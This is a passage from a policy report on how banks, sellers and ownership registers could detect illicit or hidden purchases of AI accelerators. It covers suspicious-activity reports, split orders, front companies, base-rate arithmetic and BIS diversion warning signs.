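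Licences are hard for a bank to check because BIS does not confirm to third parties that one exists. The bank has to ask its customer for a copy, and the customer may be the one breaking the rules. Getting information from BIS after filing a SAR is more promising, though the bank must first be suspicious enough to file one. The SAR tells BIS about the payment, and BIS may send back what it knows about the item and its destination. If that information establishes a violation, the bank must stop servicing the goods.

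### How useful the reports have been

There is still a reasonable case for involving banks, because almost every exported server has a payment behind it, even if no customs officer who could recognize an H100 ever sees the server. Payments also connect companies that have no visible relationship. FATF describes SARs as a key input for investigators because they reveal such links, and a bank needs no technical knowledge to report that two supposedly unrelated firms share an account holder.

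It is hard to tell how often this works for export controls. When FinCEN announced the 2023 key term, it said that BIS uses SARs in its investigations, and a BIS official predicted that the term would lead to more of them. Neither gave the number of reports or of cases that began with one, and FATF's later account of the scheme does not give totals either.

FATF reports that banks have filed more SARs under the Russian key term than under the global one, mainly because the restrictions on Russia and Belarus are broader and banks can more easily identify related transactions from the information they receive. BIS told banks in 2024 that nearly all foreign-made microelectronics fall under US controls when they are bound for Russia, Belarus or Iran, so a bank that sees an electronics distributor and a Russian connection has most of the information it needs. For advanced chips going elsewhere,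 legality can depend on the model, its speed and the buyer's ultimate parent. This suggests that banks are fairly good at enforcing rules about countries and much worse at enforcing rules about particular products. A limit on unregistered clusters would be even harder for them to enforce, because the same chip would be legal or illegal depending on how many others the owner had.

In a French case described in FATF's report, two companies bought American electronic components that ended up with a sanctioned firm in Russia. The French financial intelligence unit, Tracfin, sent banks a "call for vigilance" naming a person and several companies, and the banks responded with reports. The authorities also monitored news coverage. They froze the companies' assets and ended their operations. Financial monitoring succeeded in this case, but the banks already had names to look for.

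The Canadian case began with a tip from the police, who suspected an electronics company of shipping controlled integrated circuits. Canada's financial intelligence unit found reports that the company had received money from shell companies and transfers from possible transshipment countries. The unit's findings gave the police new suspects and prompted a further investigation. Both cases support a more modest version of the second premise. Bank records are very good for tracing a known suspect's network, but there is less evidence that they help identify the first suspect.

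The American cases in Treasury's assessment are harder to interpret, partly because the summaries rarely mention what first exposed the network. SARs are confidential, so even a case that began with one may look, in public, as if it began with customs. The cases do at least show how much money can pass through before an arrest:

| Case in Treasury's assessment | Sum that passed through | Nearest reference budget |
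|---|---|---|
| Firearms bought in the US for North Korea | About $2 million | $2 million |
| Electronics and ammunition for Russian end users | More than $12 million | $30 million |
| Payments for customers of Evita, a digital-asset company, many of them in Russia | About $530 million | $400 million |

In the North Korean case, the buyer shipped at least three containers of weapons from California. One left port in December 2023 with papers that listed its contents as a refrigerator, and later reached North Korea. The Russian network used shell companies and American bank accounts. Estonian officials intercepted at least one of its purchases, a batch of sniper bullets.

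Evita is the case most relevant to chips. US prosecutors allege that its founder moved about $530 million through the American financial system between June 2023 and January 2025, an average of more than $25 million a month, and that some of it paid for an export-controlled server. They say he told banks that the company had no dealings with Russia and altered invoices to remove Russian customers' details. The total came from many customers, so it is not comparable to one buyer spending $400 million on a cluster. Still, the case is strong evidence that a large sum does not by itself make banks recognise what a payment is for. He was caught, though, and the bank records presumably made it much easier to trace the money.

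The authorities eventually uncovered all of these cases, so we cannot infer from them what share of illicit purchases banks catch. According to FATF, countries have strengthened their laws against proliferation financing (the funding of weapons of mass destruction) since 2010, but examples of effective investigations and prosecutions "remain scarce". Nearly a third of countries did not report using SARs to detect proliferation financing, perhaps because many do not treat it as a crime. Governments have worried about procurement for these weapons for decades and have given banks official lists of the worst offenders. AI chips have had much less attention, and most of their buyers are not on any list.

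### Rules outside the United States

A buyer's bank is often in another country, and its duties there may be narrower. FATF's standard on proliferation financing requires countries to freeze the assets of people and entities that the UN Security Council has listed, and to stop others from making funds available to them. It does not require banks to look for controlled goods, so a government can meet the standard without asking its banks about GPUs. Some countries go further and connect their financial monitoring with export control, as Singapore and Malaysia do through interagency committees.

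Few governments fully comply with the freezing rule. Of the 194 countries and territories that FATF and its regional partners had assessed by April 2025, 26 were fully compliant, and 89 were partially compliant or not compliant. Assessors rated 16% as effective in practice. That share was 45% among FATF's own members and 10% among the others, which include many smaller financial centres. If banks in most countries struggle to apply a list of names, a duty to recognise AI accelerators would probably have little effect for some years.

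The European Union has concentrated on penalties. A directive of April 2024 sets common minimum standards for punishing breaches of EU sanctions, including failing to freeze assets and giving false information to conceal them. This raises the penalty for a knowing breach and gives banks a reason to screen names carefully, but it does little to help a bank find out what a distributor has sold.

### Fewer reports, or better ones

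American rules have been moving away from flagging everything. Banks have long complained of defensive reporting, in which they file SARs about doubtful transactions mainly to avoid blame. In October 2025, regulators issued guidance meant to reduce it. According to Particle News' *washington moves to pare back low value bsa reporting*, they clarified that a transaction does not require a SAR just because it is close to the $10,000 cash threshold, and that banks need not document a decision not to file.

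In April 2026, FinCEN and the banking agencies proposed a larger change. A bank with a properly established programme would normally face serious action only for "significant or systemic failures" in it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN, banking agencies propose to overhaul Bank Secrecy Act compliance* (2026). Banks would have to direct more resources to higher-risk customers. FinCEN also concedes in the proposal that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. Comments closed in June. FinCEN has set no date for a final rule, and banks would have about 12 months to comply after one is issued, according to the accounting firm BDO.

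Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that he was also considering higher thresholds for SARs and cash reports, with some credit for how long a bank has known its customer. Higher thresholds would not affect the reporting of purchases of $2 million or more unless the increase were enormous. The credit for long relationships might, depending on how Treasury designs it, because an established electronics distributor that begins diverting chips is the sort of customer a bank has known for years.

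The reforms could help or hurt chip monitoring. Investigators would have fewer worthless reports to read, and a bank with more time might look properly at a strange $30 million order. But banks would concentrate on whatever the government tells them is high-risk. FinCEN has made proliferation financing one of its priorities since 2021, and in May 2026 it issued an alert on procurement networks for Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which the law firm Willkie (2026) summarises. A company's purchase of accelerators for an unregistered cluster may resemble neither proliferation financing nor Iranian procurement. Wasil and colleagues' proposal that banks flag chip purchases for being large or unusual would also go directly against the reforms.

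The same reforms leave gaps in reporting by investment advisers, who manage much of the money behind big private projects. Advisers were due to start filing SARs in January 2026, but FinCEN has postponed this to January 2028, according to Katten's *FinCEN Finalizes 2028 Compliance Date For Adviser AML Programs* (2026).

Sharing information between banks looks more promising than changing the number of reports. The buyer's bank knows the buyer's business and the seller's bank knows what the seller deals in, so together they could often make a good guess at what was sold. In June 2026 FinCEN encouraged American institutions to use their existing legal protection for sharing information about suspected crime, including sanctions evasion, according to Willkie's *FinCEN issues guidance urging financial institutions to combat fraud through information sharing* (2026). Banks that responded to a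 FATF consultation also wanted more feedback from governments on the reports they file, which would help them learn what an illicit purchase looks like. Sharing between banks is voluntary, though, and a bank has to take an interest in a payment before it will ask another bank about it. In the example of the six servers, the bank in New York could legally share information with other American banks, but the buyer's and seller's own banks are in Malaysia and Taiwan.

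## Hidden buyers and split purchases

The third premise is that a monitor can identify the real buyer and that buyer's total purchases, but it may fail to do either. Even if a bank in the six-server example works out that the payment is for H100s, it still has only the name of a Malaysian company and an amount just under $2 million. The company may be buying for someone else, and other companies may be placing similar orders for the same person.

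### What a bank or seller can learn about an intermediary

A shell company is the easiest intermediary for a bank to notice. Its account shows no wages, rent or regular customers, and perhaps only a large deposit followed by a payment of nearly the same amount to a server reseller. A seller can check whether the company has premises and ask where the servers will run. But many lawful companies look similar. Developers often set up a new company for each data centre, with no history and few staff.

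A front company has some apparent business, which gives its bank a reason to expect payments to suppliers. The U.S. Treasury describes a 2024 indictment of two men who allegedly set up a Swiss company to obtain American semiconductors and navigation components for an Iranian maker of drone navigation systems. The company signed contracts with American manufacturers, and its payments presumably looked like those of any small electronics firm. Prosecutors or journalists have linked Janford Realtor, Hao Global, OBON and Megaspeed to similar arrangements for AI chips, though some of these accusations remain unproven.

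A reseller openly buys servers to sell them, so its bank and supplier learn little when it orders more than it could use itself. The supplier can ask who the customers are, but it may not be able to verify the answer.

A nominee is a person or company listed in the records as an owner or director but acting on someone else's instructions. Nominees are legal in many countries, and they usually pass a bank's identity checks because the nominee is a real person with a real passport. The bank learns more by asking whether that person could plausibly have the money and who actually decides what the company buys.

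### American ownership records since March 2025

The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, was supposed to give investigators a central list of company owners. Most companies would have had to tell FinCEN who owned at least 25% of them or exercised substantial control over them. In its *2024 National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* (2024), the U.S. Treasury expected the list to help with investigations of shell and front companies.

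Courts blocked and revived the requirement several times around the filing deadline of 1 January 2025. In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting every company formed in the United States, and it made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Foreign companies that register to do business in a US state must still report, but only their non-American owners. Twenty states and the District of Columbia are suing to overturn the rule. According to Land Line's *BOI reporting*, they say in their complaint that fewer than 30,000 companies must report under the rule, compared with more than 32 million under the original law.

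FinCEN also plans, by February 2027, to delete the information Americans have already reported, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). The states have asked the court to stop this, and Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that it is unclear whether the deletion has begun. The Act remains in force, so a later administration could bring reporting back, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update*. If the data had been deleted, that administration would have to collect it again, and companies that had dissolved in the meantime would probably never file.

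The loss may be fairly small for export controls. The Treasury's 2026 assessment finds that the main networks buying for weapons programmes rely mostly on foreign shell and front companies. A company in Dubai that buys from a Taiwanese reseller and never registers in a US state would not have had to report under any version of the rule. The exemption matters more for a domestic limit on unregistered clusters. Someone assembling an illegal cluster in Ohio would most naturally use American companies, and FinCEN's database would have been the easiest way to learn that several of them shared an owner.

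Banks still hold some of this information. A US bank must identify a company's beneficial owners when the company first opens an account there. Until February 2026 it had to do so again for each new account, but a FinCEN order now requires this only if the bank learns something that casts doubt on the earlier information or if its own risk procedures require it. Investigators can obtain these records through the courts, but they must already know which bank to ask and which company to ask about. With a central database, they could search for a person's name to find the companies that person owns.

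### Registers in Europe, Singapore and Hong Kong

European Union countries have had to keep central ownership registers since a 2015 directive. A 2018 directive opened them to the public, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in November 2022 that unrestricted access violated the right to privacy. Transparency International EU's *European Union’s regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) describes the rules that replaced unrestricted access. Authorities and banks can search the registers, but everyone else must show a legitimate interest in preventing money laundering or related crimes.

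Some groups automatically count as having such an interest, including journalists and people considering a transaction with the company, according to Mondaq's *AMLD6 And Beneficial Ownership Central Registers*. This could be quite useful for chips, because a server maker could look up a new customer before accepting an order, but it depends on the country. In September 2026 the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 of the 27 member states for missing deadlines for the access rules or failing to report what they had done (Abbott Pugh, *Two months on*, 2026).

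Wider public access looks unlikely. Transparency International EU cites Latvia's company register as good practice because it shows the full chain of ownership. But in the same month as the Commission's letters, the Court of Justice ruled against a Latvian law that gave everyone access to data on all of a public company's shareholders. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Judgment In The Jautiva Case*, the court objected to the indiscriminate access and did not change banks' and authorities' powers.

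From July 2027, banks will have to check what a company tells them about its owners against the central register, and a company from outside the EU will have to register its owners before it can become an EU bank's customer. Such a company must also register them if it buys real estate, a motor vehicle for €250,000 or more, or a boat or aircraft for at least €7.5 million. Servers are not on the list, so a foreign company that banks outside the EU could buy €30 million of accelerators in the EU without registering its owners. Adding computing hardware to the list would be a fairly simple reform.

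Even a complete entry may not name the real buyer. Five partners who each own 20% of a company all fall below the European threshold of 25%. The rules also require a separate check for anyone who controls the company by other means, but that control may rest on a private agreement the bank never sees. If the bank cannot identify an owner, it records the senior managers instead.

Some evidence suggests that owners care about registers. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) reports that in 2020, the year after Luxembourg created a public register, the country removed more companies from its books than it added for the first time. Some owners may have closed companies to avoid being named. Others may have closed dormant companies to avoid the paperwork, and anyone with something to hide could have moved to another country.

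Singapore and Hong Kong matter more for chips than Luxembourg because they are major trading centres for electronics. Singapore has required most companies to report their controllers to the state registrar since 2020, but only public agencies can search those filings. Since 2025 the public can also see that a director or shareholder is a nominee, but not whom the nominee acts for. Hong Kong has no central register of beneficial owners, but since 2018 each company has had to keep its own list of significant controllers and show it to law enforcement officers on request. An officer who suspects a company can quickly learn who it says its owner is, but cannot search all the lists for other companies with that owner. A foreign bank or seller must rely mainly on public lists of shareholders and directors, and on whatever the customer chooses to provide.

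### Fifty orders and one flag

Splitting a purchase gives banks more chances to notice something, but less to notice each time. If each of *n* orders has an independent chance *p* of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For $30 million split into 50 orders, with *p* at 2%, this gives the same 64% chance of at least one flag as the fifty payments considered earlier, but the flagged order would be worth only $600,000. At the prices used earlier, that buys about 12 installed H100s, fewer than the 16 that the draft treaty would let anyone own without registering. An investigator who found all 12 chips where they were supposed to be might reasonably close the case. There is only a 26% chance that banks flag two or more of the orders, which someone could then compare.

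The 64% figure is also sensitive to its assumptions. Smaller orders probably attract less attention, and if *p* were 0.5%, the chance of any flag would fall to 22%. The orders are not fully independent either, because banks use similar software, which may pass all fifty similar orders. In the extreme case, where the software flags either all the orders or none, the chance stays at 2%, so splitting does not help the monitor.

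A prosecuted case suggests that these problems are real. According to the Treasury, US prosecutors allege that from 2009 to 2019 a group used front companies and false documents to buy tobacco for North Korean companies, and that American banks processed at least 310 of the payments, worth about $74 million in total, or $240,000 each on average. If banks had had an independent 2% chance of flagging each payment, the chance that they flagged none would have been about 0.2%. Banks may therefore have flagged some of the payments, but the scheme allegedly still lasted ten years.

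### Linking the orders

When a US bank knows that one person is behind several cash deposits on the same day, it must add them together and report them if they total more than $10,000. Splitting deposits to avoid this report is a crime called structuring, but splitting a chip order into smaller wires is not structuring, because banks don't have to report wires just for being large. A bank's monitoring software may still add up a customer's payments over weeks or months and compare them with the business the customer described. This works well if one company pays for all fifty orders from one account. If several companies place the orders, someone first has to find a connection between them, such as a shared owner, address, bank account or delivery site.

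Official guidance does tell banks to look for such connections, including addresses shared with listed companies. Institute for Financial Integrity's *Navigating the Convergence of Sanctions Evasion, Export Control Evasion, and Money Laundering* (2025) describes another warning sign from US advisories, which is that a company was founded soon after the authorities listed another company in the same group or with the same people behind it. Both signs depend on comparing a customer with someone the authorities have already identified, so they would not connect fifty orders from companies that nobody has yet listed.

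How much of the purchase investigators find depends heavily on the links between the companies, as a rough example shows. Suppose ten companies each place five of the fifty orders and buy $3 million worth. Once a bank flags one order, it can find the other four in the same account. Suppose also that any two companies have a 10% chance of sharing something investigators can see. If investigators follow every link from the first company, and then the links of each company they find, they will find on average about three of the ten companies, including the first, and $9 million of the purchase. If the chance is 30%, they will find about nine companies and $27 million.

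By comparison, doubling the chance of a flag on each order from 2% to 4% raises the chance of at least one flag from 64% to 87%. For a split purchase, a monitor may gain more from better links than from more suspicious banks. Ownership registers are one of the main ways to improve the links, so the American deletions and the lack of a searchable list in Hong Kong hurt detection more than they would if every buyer used a single company. The calculation treats the links as independent, but the companies might all use the same accountant, or they might share nothing visible.

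It also assumes that investigators can see all the relevant records, and nobody currently can:

| Who | What they see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's bank | Every payment from its own customer | Orders by other companies at other banks |
| A correspondent bank | Dollar payments it handles for many companies | The goods, and usually the owners |
| The seller | The products and the delivery address it was given | Orders from other sellers |
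| FinCEN | Reports from many banks | Payments that no bank reported |

FinCEN can ask thousands of American financial institutions at once whether they hold accounts for a particular person or company, but it needs a name and grounds to suspect money laundering or terrorism. Swift, which carries much of the world's cross-border payment traffic, probably comes closest to having a record of every payment. But a US-EU agreement limits American searches of its European data to terrorism cases, and the messages do not reliably identify the goods being bought.

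The delivery site may be the best way to link split purchases, because a cluster's accelerators normally have to end up in the same building, whoever bought them. Banks rarely see the delivery address, and although the seller does, it may belong to a warehouse or freight company that forwards the goods.

### Small purchases inside large orders

A small purchase can also go unnoticed within a larger one. C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its July 2026 fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, reports that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the sales.

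Many of the chips were in large orders covering several products and suppliers, which C4ADS says makes them harder for US regulators to detect. Buyers may not always intend this, since a university building a computing platform has ordinary reasons to buy servers, storage and networking together. Either way, the bank sees one payment to an IT supplier, and the amount depends mostly on the other equipment. A monitor searching for payments that match the price of a few accelerators would miss it.

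The total is close to the lowest reference budget, but the buyers were separate institutions in at least six cities, rather than one buyer splitting a $2 million purchase. Some orders were tiny, such as the four A100s bought by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute. Linking the contracts would therefore show a pattern of demand across these institutions rather than reveal a hidden cluster.

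These buyers are also public institutions, so they do not count as non-state actors. Their public status is partly why C4ADS could find them through Chinese government documents that described the purchases, without needing bank records. A private company that bought the same four chips from the same reseller would usually have no reason to publish the contract.

### How concealment grows with the budget

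If each purchase is kept small, the number of orders and companies needed grows in proportion to the budget. The table below extends the example above, assuming $600,000 per order, five orders per company, and two people per company who know enough to expose it.

| Budget | Orders | Expected flags at 2% | Companies | People | Chance that at least one person exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 3 or 4 | 0.07 | 1 | 2 | 2% |
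| $30 million | 50 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 18% |
| $400 million | 667 | 13 | 133 | 267 | 93% |
| $4 billion | 6,667 | 133 | 1,333 | 2,667 | Almost 100% |

The last column assumes that each person has an independent 1% chance of talking to the authorities or making a serious mistake. The 1% is a guess, but other values would give a similar pattern. At $2 million, one small company can place the whole order, and the bank will most likely notice nothing unusual. Registering a company often costs no more than a few thousand dollars. At $400 million, the buyer would need to recruit and pay hundreds of people, any of whom could expose the others.

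Real networks do not grow this steadily. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, have bought tens of millions of dollars' worth of weapons and sensitive goods abroad, according to the Treasury. In September 2025, the United States sanctioned 32 people and entities involved in financing and moving military materials for them. Three months earlier, it had sanctioned just over 30 people and entities tied to three Iranians who had laundered billions of dollars. The sanctions lists are surely incomplete, but they suggest that a network can handle a hundred times as much money without a hundred times as many companies.

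A buyer with $400 million would therefore probably use a few large companies rather than 133 small ones. The newest hardware also limits how far the purchase can be split. At Bernstein's price of $9.1 million per rack, $400 million buys 43 Rubin racks, which allows at most 43 separate orders. A company that spends $9 million on a single computer must look able to afford it. It needs accounts, a plausible source of funds, and staff who can answer a supplier's technical questions. Using fewer companies reduces the number of people who know about the purchase, but each company then has to withstand much closer scrutiny.

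The strongest counterexample is the Evita case, in which the founder allegedly moved $530 million. According to the Treasury, he used just two companies and was president, treasurer and compliance officer of both. Moving a large sum evidently does not take a large organisation. But his many customers presumably handled the goods they bought. The buyer of a $400 million cluster of H100s would have to receive nearly a thousand servers, install them together and keep them running, which one person could not do alone.

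## Telling an illicit purchase from an ordinary one

The argument's fourth premise is that an illicit purchase stands out from lawful ones. Whether it does depends on how many lawful buyers spend a similar amount, and on whether a monitor can see any other difference between the purchases.

### Who buys at each budget

Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre equipment in the three months to 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Nvidia (2026) defines its hyperscale customers as the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. Its other data-centre customers are specialised AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. Hyperscale customers spent $60.1 billion in the quarter and the others $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

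The largest buyers are few and well known. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A hidden buyer could not pass for one of them, so it would have to blend in with smaller buyers.

Nvidia does not say how many customers that group has, but its sales to the group limit how many purchases there can be. Adding the earlier quarters from Nvidia's *Revenue by Market Platform* brings the group's spending over the past year to about $140 billion. The table shows how many purchases of each size this would pay for if all of the money, or a quarter of it, went to purchases of that size.

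| Budget | H100s | Likely lawful buyers | Purchases a year, at most | Purchases a year, if the money is split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 40 | University departments, startups, mid-sized firms | 70,000 | 17,500 |
| $30 million | 600 | Large companies, research centres, small AI clouds | 4,700 | 1,200 |
| $400 million | 7,900 | AI clouds, AI developers, government-backed projects | 350 | 88 |
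| $4 billion | 79,000 | The largest AI clouds and AI developers | 35 | 9 |

These figures could be too low by up to half, because accelerators are only about half the cost of a cluster and Nvidia does not receive all of the rest. But many companies buy more than once a year, so there are fewer buyers than purchases. The even split is only an assumption. A reasonable guess is thousands of lawful buyers at $2 million, hundreds at $30 million, dozens at $400 million and, including the hyperscale companies, perhaps 10 to 20 at $4 billion.

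Evidence about the larger buyers roughly fits this guess. Epoch AI thinks the most important owners after the hyperscale companies are probably "neoclouds", newer and smaller companies that rent out AI computing power. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity, enough for about ten of the $4 billion H100 clusters. Epoch AI also names Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and says there are at least dozens more. Projects that governments support to advance national interests made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies seem to own most of these projects.

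Another way to estimate the number of buyers is to count clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) drew on company announcements, news reports and existing lists to analyse 389 clusters that began operating between the start of 2019 and March 2025. It estimates that its data cover 10% to 20% of the computing capacity of all such clusters. If the data also cover 10% to 20% of clusters by number, there are about 2,000 to 4,000 in total. The real number is probably higher, because companies tend to announce their largest clusters and have little reason to mention smaller ones.

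AI clusters vary greatly in size. In March 2025 the largest known cluster, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, had cost about $7 billion, and accounted for nearly a quarter of the American capacity that Pilz and colleagues found.

Public data are much sparser for smaller clusters. Pilz and colleagues left out any cluster that, when it started, had less than 1% of the leading cluster's performance. For clusters built after 2024, Epoch AI, which maintains the data, set the minimum at 1,000 H100s, or about $50 million of hardware at the prices used earlier. New clusters of 40 or 600 H100s are therefore missing from the list. Coverage of larger clusters is also incomplete. Pilz and colleagues found about 43% of Meta's capacity, 10% of Amazon's cloud division's and none of Apple's. Epoch AI now marks the list as deprecated and directs readers to its database of individual data centres.

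Sales figures do not show how many $2 million and $30 million orders are filled. Three direct customers accounted for about 36% of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia*, but a direct customer may be a server builder that sells to many other companies. Epoch AI's ownership estimates also start from sales to direct customers. The server builders and their resellers presumably know how many orders of these sizes they fill, but nobody has published a total.

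### Why most alarms about small purchases would be false

The base rate, the share of purchases of a given size that are illicit, largely determines whether an alarm is worth investigating.

Suppose that in one year there are 10,000 lawful purchases of about $2 million each and 5 illicit ones, a base rate of 0.05%. Suppose also that a test catches 80% of the illicit purchases and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones. It would produce 4 true alarms and 100 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be true. For half the alarms to be true, the test would have to wrongly flag only 0.04% of lawful purchases.

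Now suppose that in one year there are 50 lawful purchases of about $400 million each and 1 illicit one. The same test would produce an expected 0.8 true alarms and 0.5 false ones, so over many such years about 62% of alarms would be true. This share is higher than before because there are far fewer lawful purchases to flag by mistake.

The same calculation works for any warning sign:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of illicit buyers who show it ÷ share of lawful buyers who show it).

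For this test, the term in brackets is 80 (80% ÷ 1%). It raises the odds that a $2 million purchase is illicit from 1:2,000 to 1:25, and the odds for a $400 million purchase from 1:50 to 8:5.

At $400 million a monitor could skip the test and examine all 51 purchases, which would also find the illicit purchase in the one case in five where the test misses it. Examining 10,005 purchases would take far more staff, and nearly all of the work would concern companies that had done nothing wrong. So the rarity of large purchases helps the monitor even if large illicit purchases look just as ordinary as small ones.

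An 80% detection rate may be too optimistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) assumes that only about a quarter of the computing capacity diverted to China has been discovered, with a range of 10% to 80%. The assumption is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The figure includes discovery by anyone at any time, whereas a monitor needs to find the purchase early. If the test caught only 25% of illicit purchases, a third of the alarms for $400 million purchases would be true, and about 1% of those for $2 million purchases.

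Nobody knows what share of purchases are illicit. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million) to China by the end of 2025, roughly 3% of the world's stock. That figure measures computing capacity, so the share of purchases could be different. In Epoch AI's table of 12 alleged diversions, two account for almost 90% of the H100-equivalents. If this is typical, illicit buyers make up a larger share of the biggest customers than of the small ones, which would make monitoring the top of the market even more worthwhile. But the table may overrepresent large schemes, because prosecutors and journalists are more likely to notice them. Reporters have found dozens of sellers in China who offer smuggled chips, some of them only a few dozen a month.

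### What growth does to the advantage

Sales to Nvidia's second group of customers rose only from $15.1 billion a quarter in autumn 2024 to $16.1 billion in autumn 2025, then almost tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion. If the number of lawful $400 million purchases also tripled, from 50 to 150, and there was still one illicit purchase, the test would give an average of 1.5 false alarms and 0.8 true ones. The share of alarms that are true would fall from 62% to 35%, and a second tripling would reduce it to 15%. If illicit purchases tripled too, the share would stay at 62%, but the monitor would have three times as many purchases to examine.

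Nvidia's figures do not show whether customers are placing more orders or larger ones. Larger orders would also make a given sum less conspicuous. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading AI clusters grew 1.9-fold a year. On that trend, $400 million would have bought one of the most expensive clusters in the world in 2020. The most expensive one would now cost about $21 billion, and $400 million would be about 2% of that. That share would fall below 1% around the end of 2027.

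Meanwhile, the budget a monitor has to worry about is falling. At the central rates given earlier, a capability that costs $400 million today would cost about $48 million a year from now. The monitor would then have to look for the buyer among hundreds of lawful customers rather than dozens.

### BIS's warning signs for advanced chips

A monitor can partly make up for a low base rate with better warning signs. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has the most specific official list, with 11 signs for sellers to look for in a customer. The first two refer to October 2022, when the United States first restricted exports of these chips. The table gives a judgement of how often a real startup and a reasonably careful front company would show each sign. BIS gives no figures for either.

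| Warning sign | Real startup | Front company |
|---|---|---|
| Received no advanced chips before October 2022 | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| Received some before then, but far more since | Rarely, as most are too new | Sometimes |
| Gives a home address and no other site, for more chips than one person could use | Rarely | Rarely |
| Has little online presence, or suspicious differences between the English and other versions of its website | Sometimes | Sometimes |
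| Does not say where the chips will go, or where its headquarters or parent company is | Sometimes, at first | Often |
| Names a final recipient with no obvious use for the chips, such as a freight company or mail centre | Rarely | Often |
| Has an address shared with, or similar to, that of a party on a US restricted list | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Gives an end user's address that is really a law firm, virtual office or shipping company | Sometimes | Often |
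| Is in a country that needs a licence | Depends on the country | Rarely |
| Uses a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling and space | Rarely | Often |
| Rents out computing power and cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | Sometimes | Sometimes |

The October 2022 signs are the weakest. xAI and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that journalists suspect of diverting chips, both started in 2023, so the first sign would apply to both. Yet within two years xAI had the largest known AI cluster in the world. If 95% of front companies and 60% of lawful buyers at $400 million had received no advanced chips before October 2022, the sign would raise the odds that a buyer is a front company only from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 32. The second sign is also weak because nearly every large customer has bought far more since 2022. It might still help with a small,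 long-established electronics distributor whose orders suddenly grow.

A home address is a good sign of an illicit purchase, because BIS applies this red flag only to customers who give no other site and order more than they could use themselves. Even the 40 H100s that $2 million buys draw about as much power as 30 American homes. But a buyer can avoid the red flag by renting an office. The lack of a website is weaker evidence, because an illicit buyer can set one up for very little money and a real startup may keep quiet for months before announcing a product. Differences between the language versions of a website are more informative, for example if one names a Chinese parent company and the other does not.

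The seller can tell from the country sign that the sale needs a licence, but a company set up to avoid the licence requirement would probably be in another country. An address shared with a listed company is stronger evidence, though it can be a coincidence in an office building with hundreds of tenants.

The most useful signs concern where the chips will go. A startup may not have chosen a data centre when it first asks for a price, but it should have one before the servers arrive. If half of all front companies and 1% of lawful buyers fail to show that they have a suitable site, this failure would raise the odds that a buyer spending $400 million is a front company from 1 in 50 to even. For a $2 million purchase, the odds would rise from 1 in 2,000 to only 1 in 40, so a seller would still be wrong about most of the customers it suspected.

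Several weak signs together may be weaker evidence than they seem. A monitor using the formula can multiply the effects of different signs only if the signs are independent. A company that started last year is also more likely to have a thin website and a virtual office, so a seller who counts all three may mostly be counting the company's age three times.

Banks are badly placed to use the best signs because they rarely know where the chips will go. But lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS Official* think the government now expects more of banks. Thea Kendler, who had recently run BIS's export administration, called the new guidance "critical" for banks and others that are not the exporter. Her colleague Tamer Soliman said financial firms need to catch up on export controls, despite their long experience with sanctions. A bank that lends money for a cluster could start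 by asking for the same evidence the seller asks for.

### The new cloud company problem

A well-funded front company could look almost exactly like a new cloud company. Both may be a year or two old, with few staff and a large sum from investors or lenders. Both buy far more chips than they need for their own use and have commercial reasons not to name their customers. An order for $400 million of servers is obviously strange from a furniture importer but normal for a cloud company. The dispute over OBON raises the same difficulty.

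This seriously weakens any test that relies on a company's age, size or stated business. If a monitor flagged all new cloud companies, it would flag many of the lawful buyers at $400 million, and the false-alarm rate would be far above 1%. If it exempted them, an illicit buyer would only need to call itself a cloud company to avoid suspicion.

But someone can check a cloud company's claims. The company should be able to show a lease or a building, a power supply, running servers and paying customers. BIS recommends that sellers get a written statement from the data centre that the end user is allowed to operate there and that the site can run the servers. It also recommends visiting the site or having an independent auditor confirm the statement. BIS advises extra scrutiny of data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers. The $400 million cluster would come close to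 that threshold by itself, at about 8 megawatts for H100s or 9.5 for Rubin racks.

Such checks would probably have helped in the largest case so far. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers through another company, which Epoch AI describes as a pass-through entity. According to the indictment, this company could not have stored or used the quantities it was buying. A visit to its premises, or a request for proof of its power supply, could have revealed this even to someone who did not know who was behind the company. There was a similar discrepancy at Megaspeed, which had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap does not prove diversion, but an investigator could ask Megaspeed to account for it.

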